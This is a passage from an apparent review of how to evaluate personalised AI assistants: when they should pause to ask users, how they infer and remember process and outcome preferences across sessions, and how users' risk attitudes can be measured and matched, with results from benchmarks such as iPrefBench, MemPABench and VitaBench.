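Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an assistant that pauses at such points. Before each step, it checks whether the request is incomplete or several options fit. If either is true, it gathers any missing details the user needs to choose, then pauses and presents the options. Otherwise it carries on. Ten other blind or low-vision people compared Morae with TaxyAI and OpenAI's Operator on nine tasks in a shop, a calendar and a document editor.

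| Average | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 4.03 | 2.98 | 1.92 |
| Tasks completed | 5.50 | 3.90 | 2.60 |
| Completion time (seconds) | 129.4 | 86.6 | 55.7 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 6.50 | 5.60 | 3.20 |
| Awareness of results (1–7) | 6.40 | 4.60 | 2.60 |

All ten participants preferred Morae, although it took about 50% longer than Operator. The pauses probably helped, but unlike Operator, Morae also gave sound cues and confirmed results in a form that suited screen readers, and it completed more tasks. The participants couldn't glance at the screen to check the assistant's choices, so sighted users might gain less from the pauses.

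Pausing also has drawbacks for people who don't need it. In a separate test on 256 tasks, half of which called for a pause, Morae made 69.8% of the necessary pauses, but only 59.7% of its pauses were right. It succeeded on 44.8% of the tasks that needed no pause, compared with 55.5% for Operator. One participant was happy to let the assistant proceed alone but thought others would want more pauses, and suggested letting each user set how much it pauses.

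Users welcome some interruptions more than others, and a count of questions doesn't distinguish useful ones from poor ones. In two studies of web search that Li and colleagues review, people were most satisfied when they answered a useful question, and they rated sessions with a poor question below sessions with no question.

Preferences for progress updates also vary too much to rely on the average. The same review describes an experiment by Kirmayr and colleagues (2026) with an in-car assistant, in which an update at each step raised trust and lowered frustration compared with silence. But when Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 first-time users of the assistants Operator and Manus for *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, some wanted only the final result, while others wanted updates so they could monitor the work. Users also differed in how closely they wanted to be involved in making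 slides. An assistant that sent everyone updates would follow the average result but still annoy some users.

### Which preferences to keep

The studies suggest four tests for including an attribute in an evaluation: users differ on it, the task allows it to vary, it is visible in the record, and violating a user's preference about it leaves them worse off. Ana and Ben's rebooking illustrates these tests.

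Ana and Ben differ on whether the assistant should ask before it pays, so a preference about confirmation passes the first test. Everybody wants the truth about a failed booking, so that requirement belongs in the specification for every user rather than in individual profiles. For a real population, the evaluator needs evidence that users differ, such as the split over progress updates that Shome and colleagues observed, because listing two or three plausible settings doesn't prove that people hold them.

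The task must then give the assistant a choice. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* doesn't let the assistant treat Ana and Ben differently, because it requires a "yes" from everyone. Error retry can be measured only if something fails, so the tester would have to make the first payment attempt fail. Each task in *Why Bother Me Again?* contains a decision point, where the assistant must make a choice about the attribute, every setting is feasible, and each setting leads to visibly different behaviour.

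A tester can detect a violation only if they save the full trajectory and state the preference in terms of actions. For example, "Ana wants to feel in control" is not yet measurable because no particular action would violate it, so the tester could restate it as "Ana wants to see the price and answer yes before the assistant pays."

The way an assistant completes a task can lose the user money, time, privacy or a chance to choose. Ana doesn't get to decide whether to spend €180 when the assistant pays without asking, while Ben loses a minute and gets a little annoyed when it asks. They probably wouldn't care whether it searched two fare sites in parallel or one after the other unless this caused a delay, even though the record would show the difference. A tester can check this by changing only that setting and seeing whether people's ratings or behaviour change.

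For this task, confirmation before payment is worth measuring, and so is error retry if the tester adds a failed payment. Parallel search can be dropped. Initiative passes the tests but adds little, because users who want a reactive assistant and users who want to confirm each action both want the assistant to ask before buying. Scoring both would count one complaint twice. A task such as "keep an eye on fares to Rome" would separate the two preferences better, since the assistant would have to decide whether to start anything.

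### Why one setting per person is too coarse

Giving Ana the setting "each action" and Ben the setting "silent" for everything would miss preferences that vary by task. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (Zepf, Stampf and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate how much. Its 126 participants, most of them in Germany, rated how much autonomy an in-car assistant should have for each of 14 functions, from 0, where the user does the task without support, to 4, where the system does it alone. The average ratings ranged from 0.53 for starting a film to 2.77 for giving a weather update.

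Person i's answer for function j can be written as

p_ij = m + u_i + f_j + e_ij,

where m is the overall average, u_i is how much more or less autonomy this person wants in general, f_j is how much more or less people in general want for this function, and e_ij is whatever remains. In the survey, differences between people (u_i) accounted for 20% of the variance and differences between functions (f_j) for another 20%. The remaining 60% was a mixture of personal preferences about particular functions and noise. One setting per person captures only u_i, so even a perfect one would explain about a fifth of the variation. The survey can't show how much of the 60% is noise, because each person answered only once per function. Asking the same people again a few weeks later would help to separate the two.

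Preferences may also differ between work and private life. Someone might let an assistant act alone on work tasks but want to confirm every message to their family. Li and colleagues therefore give each simulated user separate work and private-life settings for each attribute. The two settings differ in 18 of the 56 user-attribute pairs. We can't infer from this how common such differences are among real people, because the four users are based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, and the researchers themselves filled the gaps in the scripts.

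The evidence from real people is less direct because it doesn't cover whether they approve of an assistant's actions. In studies that the same paper reviews, people found phone notifications most disruptive in the middle of a task and at work. People who could adjust a chatbot's formality chose different levels for different applications, and their age, gender and job role did not predict their choices. Both findings support recording the situation along with the person.

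Ana's preference might therefore be "On private trips, ask me before you pay. On work trips, book anything the travel policy allows and tell me afterwards." Ben's might be "Don't ask, unless it costs more than €400." Rules like these are easy to check in a record, but the number of rules grows quickly. Three attributes, two contexts and four kinds of action make 24 settings per person, and few people would fill in that many before rebooking a flight.

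## Finding out what a particular user prefers

If Ana won't fill in 24 settings, the assistant has to learn her preferences some other way. It can ask her, infer them from what she did in the past, or remember how she reacted in earlier sessions. Asking takes her time and stalls the task until she answers. Inferring takes none of her time, but the assistant needs access to her records and may act on a wrong guess before she notices. Remembering works only after she has corrected the assistant, perhaps several times.

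The finished task rarely shows how the assistant arrived at the user's preference. If the assistant books the right restaurant, it may have asked, looked up past bookings or guessed. A tester therefore has to control what information is available to the assistant and record what it asks.

### Asking for what only the user knows

Early tests of whether an assistant asks for missing details, such as *UserBench* (2025), paired it with a simulated user who held some back. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the assistant in such tests has no record of the user's past behaviour. It can learn the missing details only by asking, so the tests can't penalise questions that such a record would have answered.

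iPrefBench supplies that history. It runs on a simulated iPhone with 26 mock apps, which hold the data of one invented person, Jordan Avery. The assistant gets a log of 3,051 events, from restaurant bookings to workouts, and can send Jordan questions. A language model plays Jordan and answers only what the assistant asks. Each of the 130 tasks leaves something out. When Jordan says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the log shows which restaurant that is, but nothing in it gives tomorrow's time or party size. Ning and colleagues call the restaurant *inferable* and the other two details *ask-only*.

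Human reviewers made this distinction sharper than it would be in real life. When the log contained mixed evidence about a preference, they edited the log until it supported a clear one. For details the assistant could learn only by asking, they chose values different from the app's defaults where possible, so that an assistant would seldom succeed by accepting the values already in the form.

The benchmark scores questions with two numbers. For task t, let U_t be the set of ask-only details, Q_t the list of separate requests for information that the assistant makes, and E_t the set of ask-only details it asks about at least once. Summed over all tasks,

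recall = Σ|E_t| / Σ|U_t| and precision = Σ|E_t| / Σ|Q_t|.

Suppose the time and party size are ask-only, and the assistant asks, "Which restaurant, and what time?" Recall is 1/2 because the assistant asked for one of the two ask-only details. Precision is also 1/2 because one of its two requests was for an ask-only detail. If the assistant asks about the time again, precision drops to 1/3, because the repeat counts as another request but doesn't cover a new ask-only detail.

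A task succeeds only if the assistant carries out every required action and gets every personal choice right. All figures below are percentages.

| Model | Task success | Actions done | Inferable choices right | Ask-only choices right | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7 | 91.6 | 76.3 | 51.3 | 44.2 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2 | 83.1 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
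| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2 | 78.6 | 69.2 | 40.1 | 23.9 | 77.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2 | 85.8 | 73.0 | 39.3 | 15.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5 | 77.6 | 67.8 | 33.2 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0 | 79.6 | 67.5 | 21.1 | 10.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2 | 77.5 | 62.1 | 29.4 | 21.2 | 70.6 |

The assistants could mostly operate the apps, but they asked about fewer than half of the details that only Jordan knew. Kimi K3 asked about 15.9% of them, yet it got 39.3% of the choices that depended on such details right. The first figure pools all the details and the second averages over tasks, so they aren't quite comparable, but the gap is wide enough that many of the right choices were probably lucky guesses. Grading only the outcome would give those guesses full credit.

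Ning and colleagues also read the failed runs of Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B and found four kinds of error in the personal choices:

- Silent default: the assistant never treats an ask-only detail as open. Given a round trip without dates, it booked the dates the app had filled in.
- Silent guess: the assistant notices the gap and fills it without asking. Jordan wanted a ride with friends, and it ordered a car with one seat too few.
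- Missed inference: the log reveals a preference that the assistant never considers. Jordan usually takes bar seating at Japanese pubs, but the assistant left the seating field at "No Preference".
- Wrong inference: the assistant uses the log but draws the wrong conclusion. It started recording a run as Jordan's usual morning workout, although Jordan had switched to cycling.

At least one of these appeared in 89% of Sonnet 5's failed runs and 84% of Qwen's. A silent default and a silent guess look the same in the finished booking, so a tester needs the assistant's reasoning to tell them apart. Qwen's reasoning often included the option of asking but ended in a guess. Nearly all the questions the assistants did ask were specific and answerable, so wording was not the problem. They asked 2.3 times as often when Jordan's preferred option was unavailable, so an obstacle on the screen prompts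 questions more often than a gap in the request does.

Telling the assistant to look for gaps and ask about them before starting raised success rates but lowered precision. Sonnet 5's success rose from 39.2% to 53.8% and its recall from 25.7% to 85.0%, while its precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%. Qwen3.8-27B's success rose from 26.2% to 35.4%, and its precision fell from 70.6% to 60.9%. These figures imply that Sonnet 5's needless requests rose from about one in every seven tasks to about one per task. Jordan got 19 more successful tasks, along with roughly 110 more needless requests. Some users would gladly accept that tradeoff and others wouldn't, and iPrefBench collects no satisfaction ratings that could show whether it is worthwhile.

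Precision also depends on a particular definition of a needless question. "Shall I pay €180?" doesn't ask for a missing detail, so it would probably count against the assistant, even though it is the one question Ana insists on. The measure suits Ben better. To test an assistant for Ana, an evaluator should count confirmations separately and compare them with her own setting.

A question also helps only if the user answers it. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li and colleagues) reviews a study by Abbas and colleagues (2026) in which an assistant contacted people twice a day. In roughly a third of the conversations, they never replied to its final message. If Ana is in a meeting, she may not answer the question about the last seat on the plane.

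### When more information about the user doesn't help

Asking more questions produced no such gain in *PersonaCUABench*, where task success fell by about a third when simulated people phrased the requests. Li and colleagues tried two ways to recover the loss with GPT-6 Astra, using the same opening requests each time.

One approach was to show the assistant the user's profile. Success on information tasks fell slightly, by 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.051), and success on tasks that change a website rose by 0.028, which could be due to chance. The assistant adapted its style to the user. On information tasks, experts got longer answers and rated them 0.34 points higher, though their task success didn't improve. Older adults got shorter answers, which met fewer requirements (2.26 on average, down from 2.61) and didn't please them any more than before. A profile of someone's age,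 income and patience helps an assistant decide how to write to them, but it doesn't include what they want from the current task, such as the price they have in mind.

The other was to make the assistant ask at least one question before acting. The share of personal requests in which it asked a question rose from 38% to 100%, and the average run took 9.5 more steps. Success went from 0.434 to 0.421, a change well within chance (interval for the difference −0.042 to +0.018). On tasks that change a site, success with the original instructions, which were already complete, fell from 0.583 to 0.472. Five of these runs went from pass to fail and one from fail to pass. In the five new failures, the simulated user had answered with a condition that wasn't in the instruction, such as a year for which the site had no data, and the assistant followed it.

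Assistants in the main experiment also tended to ask about the wrong things. Of 609 questions across the nine models, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already said, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Even after asking about a missing requirement, assistants often failed to meet it. On information tasks, they met it in only 10 of 33 cases.

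The 24% figure makes the assistants look worse than they were. On tasks that change a site, they asked a question in 16% of the runs where the user told them to act and in 78% of the runs where the user wanted to review the work first. Most of the questions in the latter runs asked the user to confirm. A user who asked to review an offer would not call that confirmation a waste, even if it repeats what they said.

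The answers were probably the main reason asking helped Jordan but not these users. Ning and colleagues gave their simulated user the exact values that the checker would look for, and found 86 of 89 replies accurate and limited to what the assistant had asked. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of replies added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. Runs with a contradictory reply scored 0.14, against 0.29 for other runs in which the assistant asked a question. Real people also add new conditions when asked a question, so a tester should check whether the specification includes the user's replies before concluding that questions are useless.

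### Inferring preferences from past behaviour

Inference suits Ben, who would rather not answer any questions. It may also work nearly as well with a small part of a user's history as with all of it, although some system still has to search the full history for the relevant part. When Ning and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B no history, it got 35% of the inferable choices right. It got 63% right with the 50 log entries most relevant to the task, and did no better with the full log of 3,051.

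With more history, Qwen asked fewer needless questions, but its recall on details it could learn only by asking fell from 33.6% with no history to 21.2% with all of it. It made some of its guesses by reading too much into past behaviour. The log also misled assistants when Jordan's habits had recently changed or when a request departed from them. They made worse personal choices on those tasks, with no comparable drop in the actions they completed. This failure is easy to miss because the assistant still does everything it set out to do, but follows habits that don't apply.

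Inferring preferences will usually be harder than it is with one tidy log for one person. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 56 simulated users and more than 2,000 preferences, such as avoiding spicy food because of a stomach condition. Each user has a series of at least ten tasks involving deliveries, local shops and restaurants, and travel. Between tasks, the assistant receives new conversations and records of what the user browsed, ordered, reviewed and searched for. Some of these records reflect a preference, and others are irrelevant or misleading. Preferences also appear, disappear and change over time.

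Some preferences depend on the circumstances. Suppose Ben orders soup on cold days and salad on warm ones. The assistant can learn this rule from his past orders, but it still has to check the forecast or ask him before it orders lunch.

A language model grades each task against a list of criteria, and every assistant attempts each task four times. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, succeeded in 50.3% of attempts when given the full history. It succeeded at least once in four attempts on 66.4% of tasks but all four times on only 33.7%, so a user who repeated a request would often get a different result. Models released since then may well score higher.

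Chen and colleagues also replaced the full history with one of two kinds of memory. In one, the assistant keeps its own notes and updates them as records arrive. In the other, a program stores the records and retrieves those most similar to the request. The table shows the average success rate for some of the models, all with extended reasoning turned on.

| Model | Full history | Own notes | Retrieved records |
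|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.3% | 45.4% | 43.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro | 47.4% | 42.8% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.2% | 44.9% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 42.1% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.1% | 37.8% | 32.0% |

Chen and colleagues say that most models did worse with memory. Their full results support this for retrieval but are more mixed for notes, which improved the score in 14 of 27 configurations, mostly the weaker ones. The strongest models did better with the whole history, probably because they could find the relevant parts themselves and any summary leaves out some information.

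Models did much worse on preferences that depend on circumstances. Claude models averaged 46.0% on personalisation and 27.4% on tasks where they had to notice that information was missing and find it. DeepSeek models averaged 44.1% and 27.8%. iPrefBench found the same weakness with details that models could learn only by asking.

Assistants can fail even when they don't have to infer what the user prefers. When Chen and colleagues gave the assistants the user's true preferences, DeepSeek reached only 52.7% and Claude 51.2%. Assistants often chose a popular or highly rated item over one that suited the user. To tell whether an assistant chose badly because it misread the user or because it ignored what it knew, an evaluator needs a second run that supplies the preference directly.

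Nearly all the information in these histories is about outcome preferences. Ana's past bookings can show that she likes aisle seats, but not that she wants to approve payments, because until now she made every payment herself. Evidence about process preferences comes mostly from how she reacts to an assistant, and the assistant has to keep that evidence from one session to the next.

### Remembering across sessions

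Li and colleagues built MemPABench, the benchmark in *Why Bother Me Again?*, to test this kind of memory. Each of its four simulated users has a setting for each of 14 process preferences in two contexts, which makes 28 settings per user and 112 in all. Each user goes through 99 sessions with the assistant over four simulated months. In 94 of them, the assistant works live on a task that forces a choice about one setting. The other five are scripted events in which something the assistant did leads the user to change a setting. For example, a user might start to require confirmation after a message went out too early.

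The user only reacts to what the assistant does, for example by objecting to a reminder nobody asked for, and never names a setting. Each stable setting comes up in three sessions, and each changing setting comes up in three sessions before it changes and two after. Two annotators checked a sample of sessions and found that the reactions conveyed the preference 99.3% of the time.

The benchmark divides the work into three stages. Suppose Ana complains in March that the assistant paid for a private trip without asking. For the assistant, *acquiring* the preference means storing something like "ask before paying on private trips" in memory. *Selecting* means finding that note when it has another private trip to book in June, and choosing to ask. *Carrying out* means actually stopping and waiting for her answer.

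To see directly which setting the assistant selects, Li and colleagues make it declare its choice through a tool when it decides. A program that doesn't know the right setting then carries out the choice, for instance by holding a payment until the user approves. After the last session, a short test covers each of the 28 settings. Before each change, tests cover the five settings about to change. The assistant can consult its memory but not the old conversations, and the researchers discard whatever happens in a test so that it can't influence the next one.

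Because the users are based on television characters, a model might recognise a character and guess that user's settings. Li and colleagues replaced the names and places and asked the four models to predict all the settings without any sessions. The models got 53.2% right with the original identities and 46.4% with the anonymised profiles, which is close to the 45.2% expected from chance. (Ten preferences have two settings and four have three, so chance is (10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/3) / 14.) The check rules out recognition as an explanation for the results.

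The four memory systems use two designs. File memory condenses older conversation into a text file, and the assistant reads the whole file every time. Simple retrieval, Mem0 and MemOS store messages or extracted notes and show the assistant up to ten items that resemble the user's current message. Li and colleagues ran each system with GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They added one condition with no memory and one in which the assistant received the right setting directly. The table gives averages over the four models.

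| Memory | Settings chosen correctly | Right in both contexts, where they differ | Right before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Simple retrieval | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Told the setting | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

File memory was the only kind of memory that beat having none, by 9.6 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 15.6). That is fewer than three extra settings out of 28, after 94 live sessions in which the user kept reacting. The gain was about 20 points for one user but only about 5 for two of the others, so four different users could have produced quite a different average.

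### Why the memories failed

The retrieval systems mostly failed to select the applicable preference. Li and colleagues sampled tests and checked what information the assistant had just before it chose. An applicable preference appeared in 60 of 111 cases with file memory but in only 7 of 334 with the three retrieval systems. These systems search for text that resembles the current request. A request to book a trip brings back earlier trips, with their dates and companions, but misses a remark like "please don't do that again" because it doesn't resemble the request.

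In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder at work. All four memory systems had stored the objection, but simple retrieval returned only the reminder, and Mem0 and MemOS returned other events. With these three, the assistant chose to send unprompted messages again. With file memory, it saw the objection and chose correctly. When retrieval fails like this, the assistant seems to the user never to have listened, even though the complaint was stored.

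File memory avoids this problem because the assistant always reads the whole file. But condensing months of conversation into a page of rules tends to remove the circumstances in which each rule applied. For example, one user asked the assistant in a private session to handle one task at a time, and the file listed this under a general heading about how to work. When the user later corrected the assistant at work, the file included the correction only as an exception for closely related items. The user wanted all topics in one organised reply at work, but with three of the four models the assistant chose to handle them one at a time in every repeat.

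When the work and private settings in a pair differed, the assistant with file memory applied one context's setting in the other 26.9% of the time. Overall accuracy can hide this error because only 18 of the 56 pairs differ. An assistant that learned one correct setting per pair and used it everywhere would get 94 of the 112 settings right, or 84%, but it would not get both settings right in any of the 18 pairs that differ. If Ana wants to approve payments on private trips only, an evaluator has to test the assistant on both kinds of trip and give credit only when it gets both right.

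File memory did help with changes over time, although 25.4% is still low. On changed settings and on pairs that differ by context, most of the wrong choices matched what the same model chose with no memory. A weak or ambiguous memory doesn't override a model's default choices.

These habits persist even when the assistant receives the right setting and selects it. A model judge scored from 1 to 5 how well its replies then matched the user's setting. For 25 of the settings, 95% of replies scored 4 or higher, but for the other five only 60% did. Three of those five call for saying less (a terse answer, no reasons, or a single recommendation). In one run, the assistant correctly chose to give no reasons but then added a section headed "Why that day:" that listed three. The other two settings call for asking about missing information, either all at once or one item at a time, but the assistant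 tended to ask too little and assume the rest.

The models also had more trouble selecting preferences about what the assistant does, such as whether it asks before acting, than preferences about how its replies read. Without memory, they chose the preferences about actions less accurately than a random pick would. This matters for Ana, whose complaint is about an action, because an assistant that learns to write to her in the right tone may still pay without asking.

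Evaluators can use the two extra conditions in MemPABench to locate such a failure. They can run Ana's booking once with no memory, once with the memory built from her earlier sessions, and once with "ask before paying on private trips" written into the instructions. If the assistant pays without asking even in the last run, better memory won't help. If it asks only in the last run, evaluators should check whether the memory holds her complaint and whether the assistant saw it before paying. If it asks in all three, it may just ask everyone, which evaluators can check with a run that uses Ben's settings.

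## Measuring risk attitudes and whether the assistant follows them

Ana can tell an assistant to ask before it pays, and the record shows whether it asked. Her attitude to risk is harder to put into words. She may know that she dislikes taking risks with flights, but not whether she would pay €20 or €60 extra for a ticket she can cancel. Yet whenever the assistant chooses between a cheap fare and a flexible one, it has to decide, at least implicitly, how much safety is worth.

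People with the same tastes and beliefs can still differ in how much risk they will accept. In an example from Clatterbuck and colleagues, the diners Nate and Kate share both, but Nate tries the popular restaurant and Kate books the reliable one.

### Expected utility and risk aversion

*Utility* is a number for how much a person values an outcome. The *expected utility* of an action A is its average utility over the possible states of the world S_i, weighted by their probabilities:

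EU(A) = Σ p(S_i) × u(A, S_i).

Suppose dinner at the popular restaurant is worth 10 to each diner, dinner at the reliable one is worth 4, and a failed attempt is worth 0. Trying the popular restaurant then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is more than 4, so Nate's choice maximises expected utility and Kate's doesn't.

Kate isn't necessarily making a mistake, because an average leaves out the spread of outcomes. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare a coin flip with a gain of 10 or a loss of 1 to a coin flip with a gain of 1,000,010 or a loss of 1,000,001. Both have an expected utility of 4.5, but hardly anyone would find them equally attractive. Risk-averse people like Kate accept a lower average in return for a narrower spread.

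Economists can fit a good deal of risk aversion into expected utility by assuming that each extra euro adds less utility than the one before. That doesn't work for a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. People face two choices:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
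| Choice 2 | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Most people take the safer option in choice 1 and the riskier option in choice 2. If nothing has a utility of 0, and $1 million and $5 million have utilities u₁ and u₅, then choice 1 implies u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁, or 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅. Choice 2 implies 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁. No values of u₁ and u₅ satisfy both inequalities.

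The philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* does allow both choices. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For a gamble that gives the better of two outcomes with probability p,

REU = u(worst) + r(p) × (u(best) − u(worst)).

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², good outcomes count for less. A coin flip that wins 200 or loses 100 has an expected utility of 50, but its risk-weighted value is −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so a person with this r would turn it down. The same r produces the Allais pattern if, for instance, utility is the square root of the prize in millions. The safer option then has the higher risk-weighted value in choice 1 (1 versus 0.992), and the riskier option has the higher value in choice 2 (0.022 versus 0.012).

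Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against building any such theory into an assistant. Experiments consistently show that people depart from expected utility, but the results differ on which theory describes them best, and one person may fit different theories in different situations. An evaluator doesn't need a complete theory, only an estimate of how the user chooses in the kind of decision the assistant will make.

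### Copying the user's attitude or setting limits on it

It isn't obvious that an assistant should match its user's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models. In the *proxy* model, the assistant represents the user and copies their attitude. In the *off-the-shelf tool* model, the developer sets the attitude or tightly restricts it, perhaps by letting users choose from a few options.

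The case for a proxy is that many people care about the risks taken in their name, as well as the results. A financial adviser might stake a cautious client's retirement savings on a wild bet and win, leaving her slightly richer than a safe investment would have. If she cares about not being exposed to such risks, and not only about money, the adviser has wronged her despite the profit. A satisfaction rating she gives after seeing the balance could easily fail to reflect this. The case is stronger when the assistant writes emails or arranges meetings as the user, because other people will take its boldness or caution for the user's own.

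The case for a tool is that a risk attitude is often only a means to something else, and sometimes a poor one. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a brokerage's hypothetical figures for 1970 to 2014, in which $10,000 grew to $389,519 in a conservative portfolio and $892,028 in an aggressive one. The aggressive portfolio's worst loss was 44.4%, compared with 14.0% for the conservative one. A saver who avoided that risk every year would have retired with less than half the money, which may be the outcome she feared most. Tools can also give users better information about what to expect. A developer who offers a cautious, a moderate and a bold travel assistant can publish how often each one's users miss flights and how long they wait at airports, whereas an assistant fitted to one person has no comparable track record.

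A pure proxy would also have to copy reckless users. A self-driving car shouldn't go 30 miles per hour over the limit just because its owner would, since that endangers other people. Caution can lead to speeding too, because a car whose passenger dreads being late might calculate that speeding is the surest way to arrive on time. The right response is less clear when a user wants to put all his savings into lottery tickets, because he is mainly risking his own money and stopping him is paternalistic. One compromise is for the assistant to copy the user's attitude only within a range that the developer considers reasonable. An evaluator then has to know the range, because a mismatch outside it is intended and shouldn't count as a failure.

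Developers also need a default for users whose risk attitude they don't know. Buchak argues for assuming the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, you need your passengers' permission to drive them with broken seatbelts, but not to make them late by fixing the belts first. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this principle accounts for the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains, which gives a bold investor with a timid adviser a legitimate complaint. Overall, they prefer the tool model, partly because they doubt that anyone can measure an individual's attitude finely enough to copy it.

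### Price lists and certainty equivalents

Researchers usually measure risk attitudes with a *price list*, a series of choices between a safer and a riskier option in which one of them gradually improves. The point where a person switches reveals their attitude. In a well-known version by Holt and Laury (2002), the safer option pays $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment rises from 1 in 10 in the first row to certainty in the tenth. A risk-neutral person takes the safer option in the first four rows and then switches, while a risk-averse person switches later. Depending on the condition, 56–81% of participants were risk-averse, 13–29% were risk-neutral and 6–15% were risk-seeking.

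A travel assistant could measure risk attitudes with flights instead of lotteries. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest offering a choice between two layovers. The long one gives a 40% chance of a 14-hour journey and a 60% chance of 16 hours, while the short one gives a 40% chance of 8 hours and a 60% chance of 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so a user who prefers the long layover is probably responding to the spread in journey times. The assistant could then gradually lengthen the safer journey until the user switches to the other one.

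When the safer option is a sure amount, the switching point is the certainty equivalent. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, measured it for language models. In their basic test, a model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (otherwise nothing) and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. They put each of the 11 offers to the model 50 times, then fitted a curve to the share of sure choices:

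P(sure | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx)).

The certainty equivalent is −a/b, the amount x at which this share is 50%. Subtracting it from the gamble's average of 10 gives the *risk premium*, the expected gain the model gives up for certainty.

A model that chooses the gamble over a sure 9 tokens but takes a sure 10 gets a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, because the curve crosses 50% midway between the two offers. The gamble also averages 10 tokens, so a risk-neutral model could take the sure 10. A certainty equivalent of 9.5 therefore counts as risk-neutral on this scale, with a 95% interval of 9.02 to 9.98. Smaller steps between offers would narrow the interval.

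### Nine matches out of eleven

Suppose a user has a certainty equivalent of 7.5 tokens and her assistant has one of 9.5. She takes any sure amount of 8 or more, and the assistant takes any sure amount of 10 or more. They disagree only at 8 and 9, so they agree on 9 of the 11 offers, or 82%. This agreement rate doesn't show that the assistant gambles in both disagreements when she would take the sure amount.

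The same numbers can describe a plane ticket. The user has a meeting abroad with a 50% chance of moving to another day. A non-refundable ticket costs €100, but if the meeting moves, she has to buy another one for €200, so she pays either €100 or €300. With a refundable ticket, she can get her money back and buy the same kind of ticket for the new date, so she pays the same amount either way if the refundable fare doesn't change. Compared with the worst case of €300, the non-refundable ticket saves €200 or nothing, and a refundable ticket at €220 saves €80 for certain. At €10 per token, these savings equal the original offers.

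| Sure amount (tokens) | Refundable fare | The user buys | The assistant buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | €250 to €230 | Non-refundable | Non-refundable |
| 8 and 9 | €220 and €210 | Refundable | Non-refundable |
| 10 to 15 | €200 to €150 | Refundable | Refundable |

She values the non-refundable ticket the same as a sure saving of €75. The assistant's choice therefore costs her the equivalent of €5 when the refundable fare is €220 and €15 when it is €210. Half the time the meeting isn't moved, and she won't notice the loss because she has paid only €100. When the meeting is moved, she pays €80 or €90 more than the refundable fare she would have chosen.

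The agreement rate doesn't show whether the assistant takes more or less risk than the user wants. An assistant with a certainty equivalent of 5.5 would also agree with this user on 9 of 11 offers, but it would buy refundable tickets she considers overpriced. The rate also depends on which offers the tester includes. If the test used only sure amounts from 7 to 10, the user and the original assistant would agree on 2 of 4 offers. It is better to report the difference between the two certainty equivalents with its sign, here +2 tokens towards risk, and to list the offers on which they disagree.

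The wording of the question can also shift the user's answer. People tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and to accept it when choosing between losses. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, 72% chose the safe programme against an epidemic when the researchers described the options as lives saved. When they described the same options as deaths, 78% chose the risky one. The table above treats the fares as savings, but a booking site shows costs. A user's answers about tokens may therefore make her look more cautious than she is when she buys a ticket, so a tester should ask about fares as she will see them.

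### Stating a preference or showing it

An assistant can learn a user's attitude to risk from what she says or from what she chooses. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested both methods with 267 adults in the United States. Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions telling an AI how to choose for them, with their earlier choices available to look back at. Ellis and Huang gave the choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 and the instructions to another, and each copy predicted what the person would choose from 13 new pairs. The participants then made those choices themselves, without knowing that their choices would be used to score the AI. Any of these decisions could determine a bonus payment, so people had a reason to choose carefully and write useful instructions.

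| What the AI received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| Instructions an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |

The difference between 71% and 74% is statistically significant but small. The 65% shows how much an AI can predict without knowing anything about the person. The AI that was given the person's choices got 99% of the easy lottery pairs right, such as those in which one lottery was better in every respect. It got 69% of the hard pairs right and 70% of the pairs designed to bring out Allais-type behaviour. A standard economic model with one risk parameter per person, fitted to the same 13 choices, did about as well overall, at 75%. People don't always repeat their own choices, and nobody faced exactly the same pair twice, so we can't tell how close these scores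 are to the best possible.

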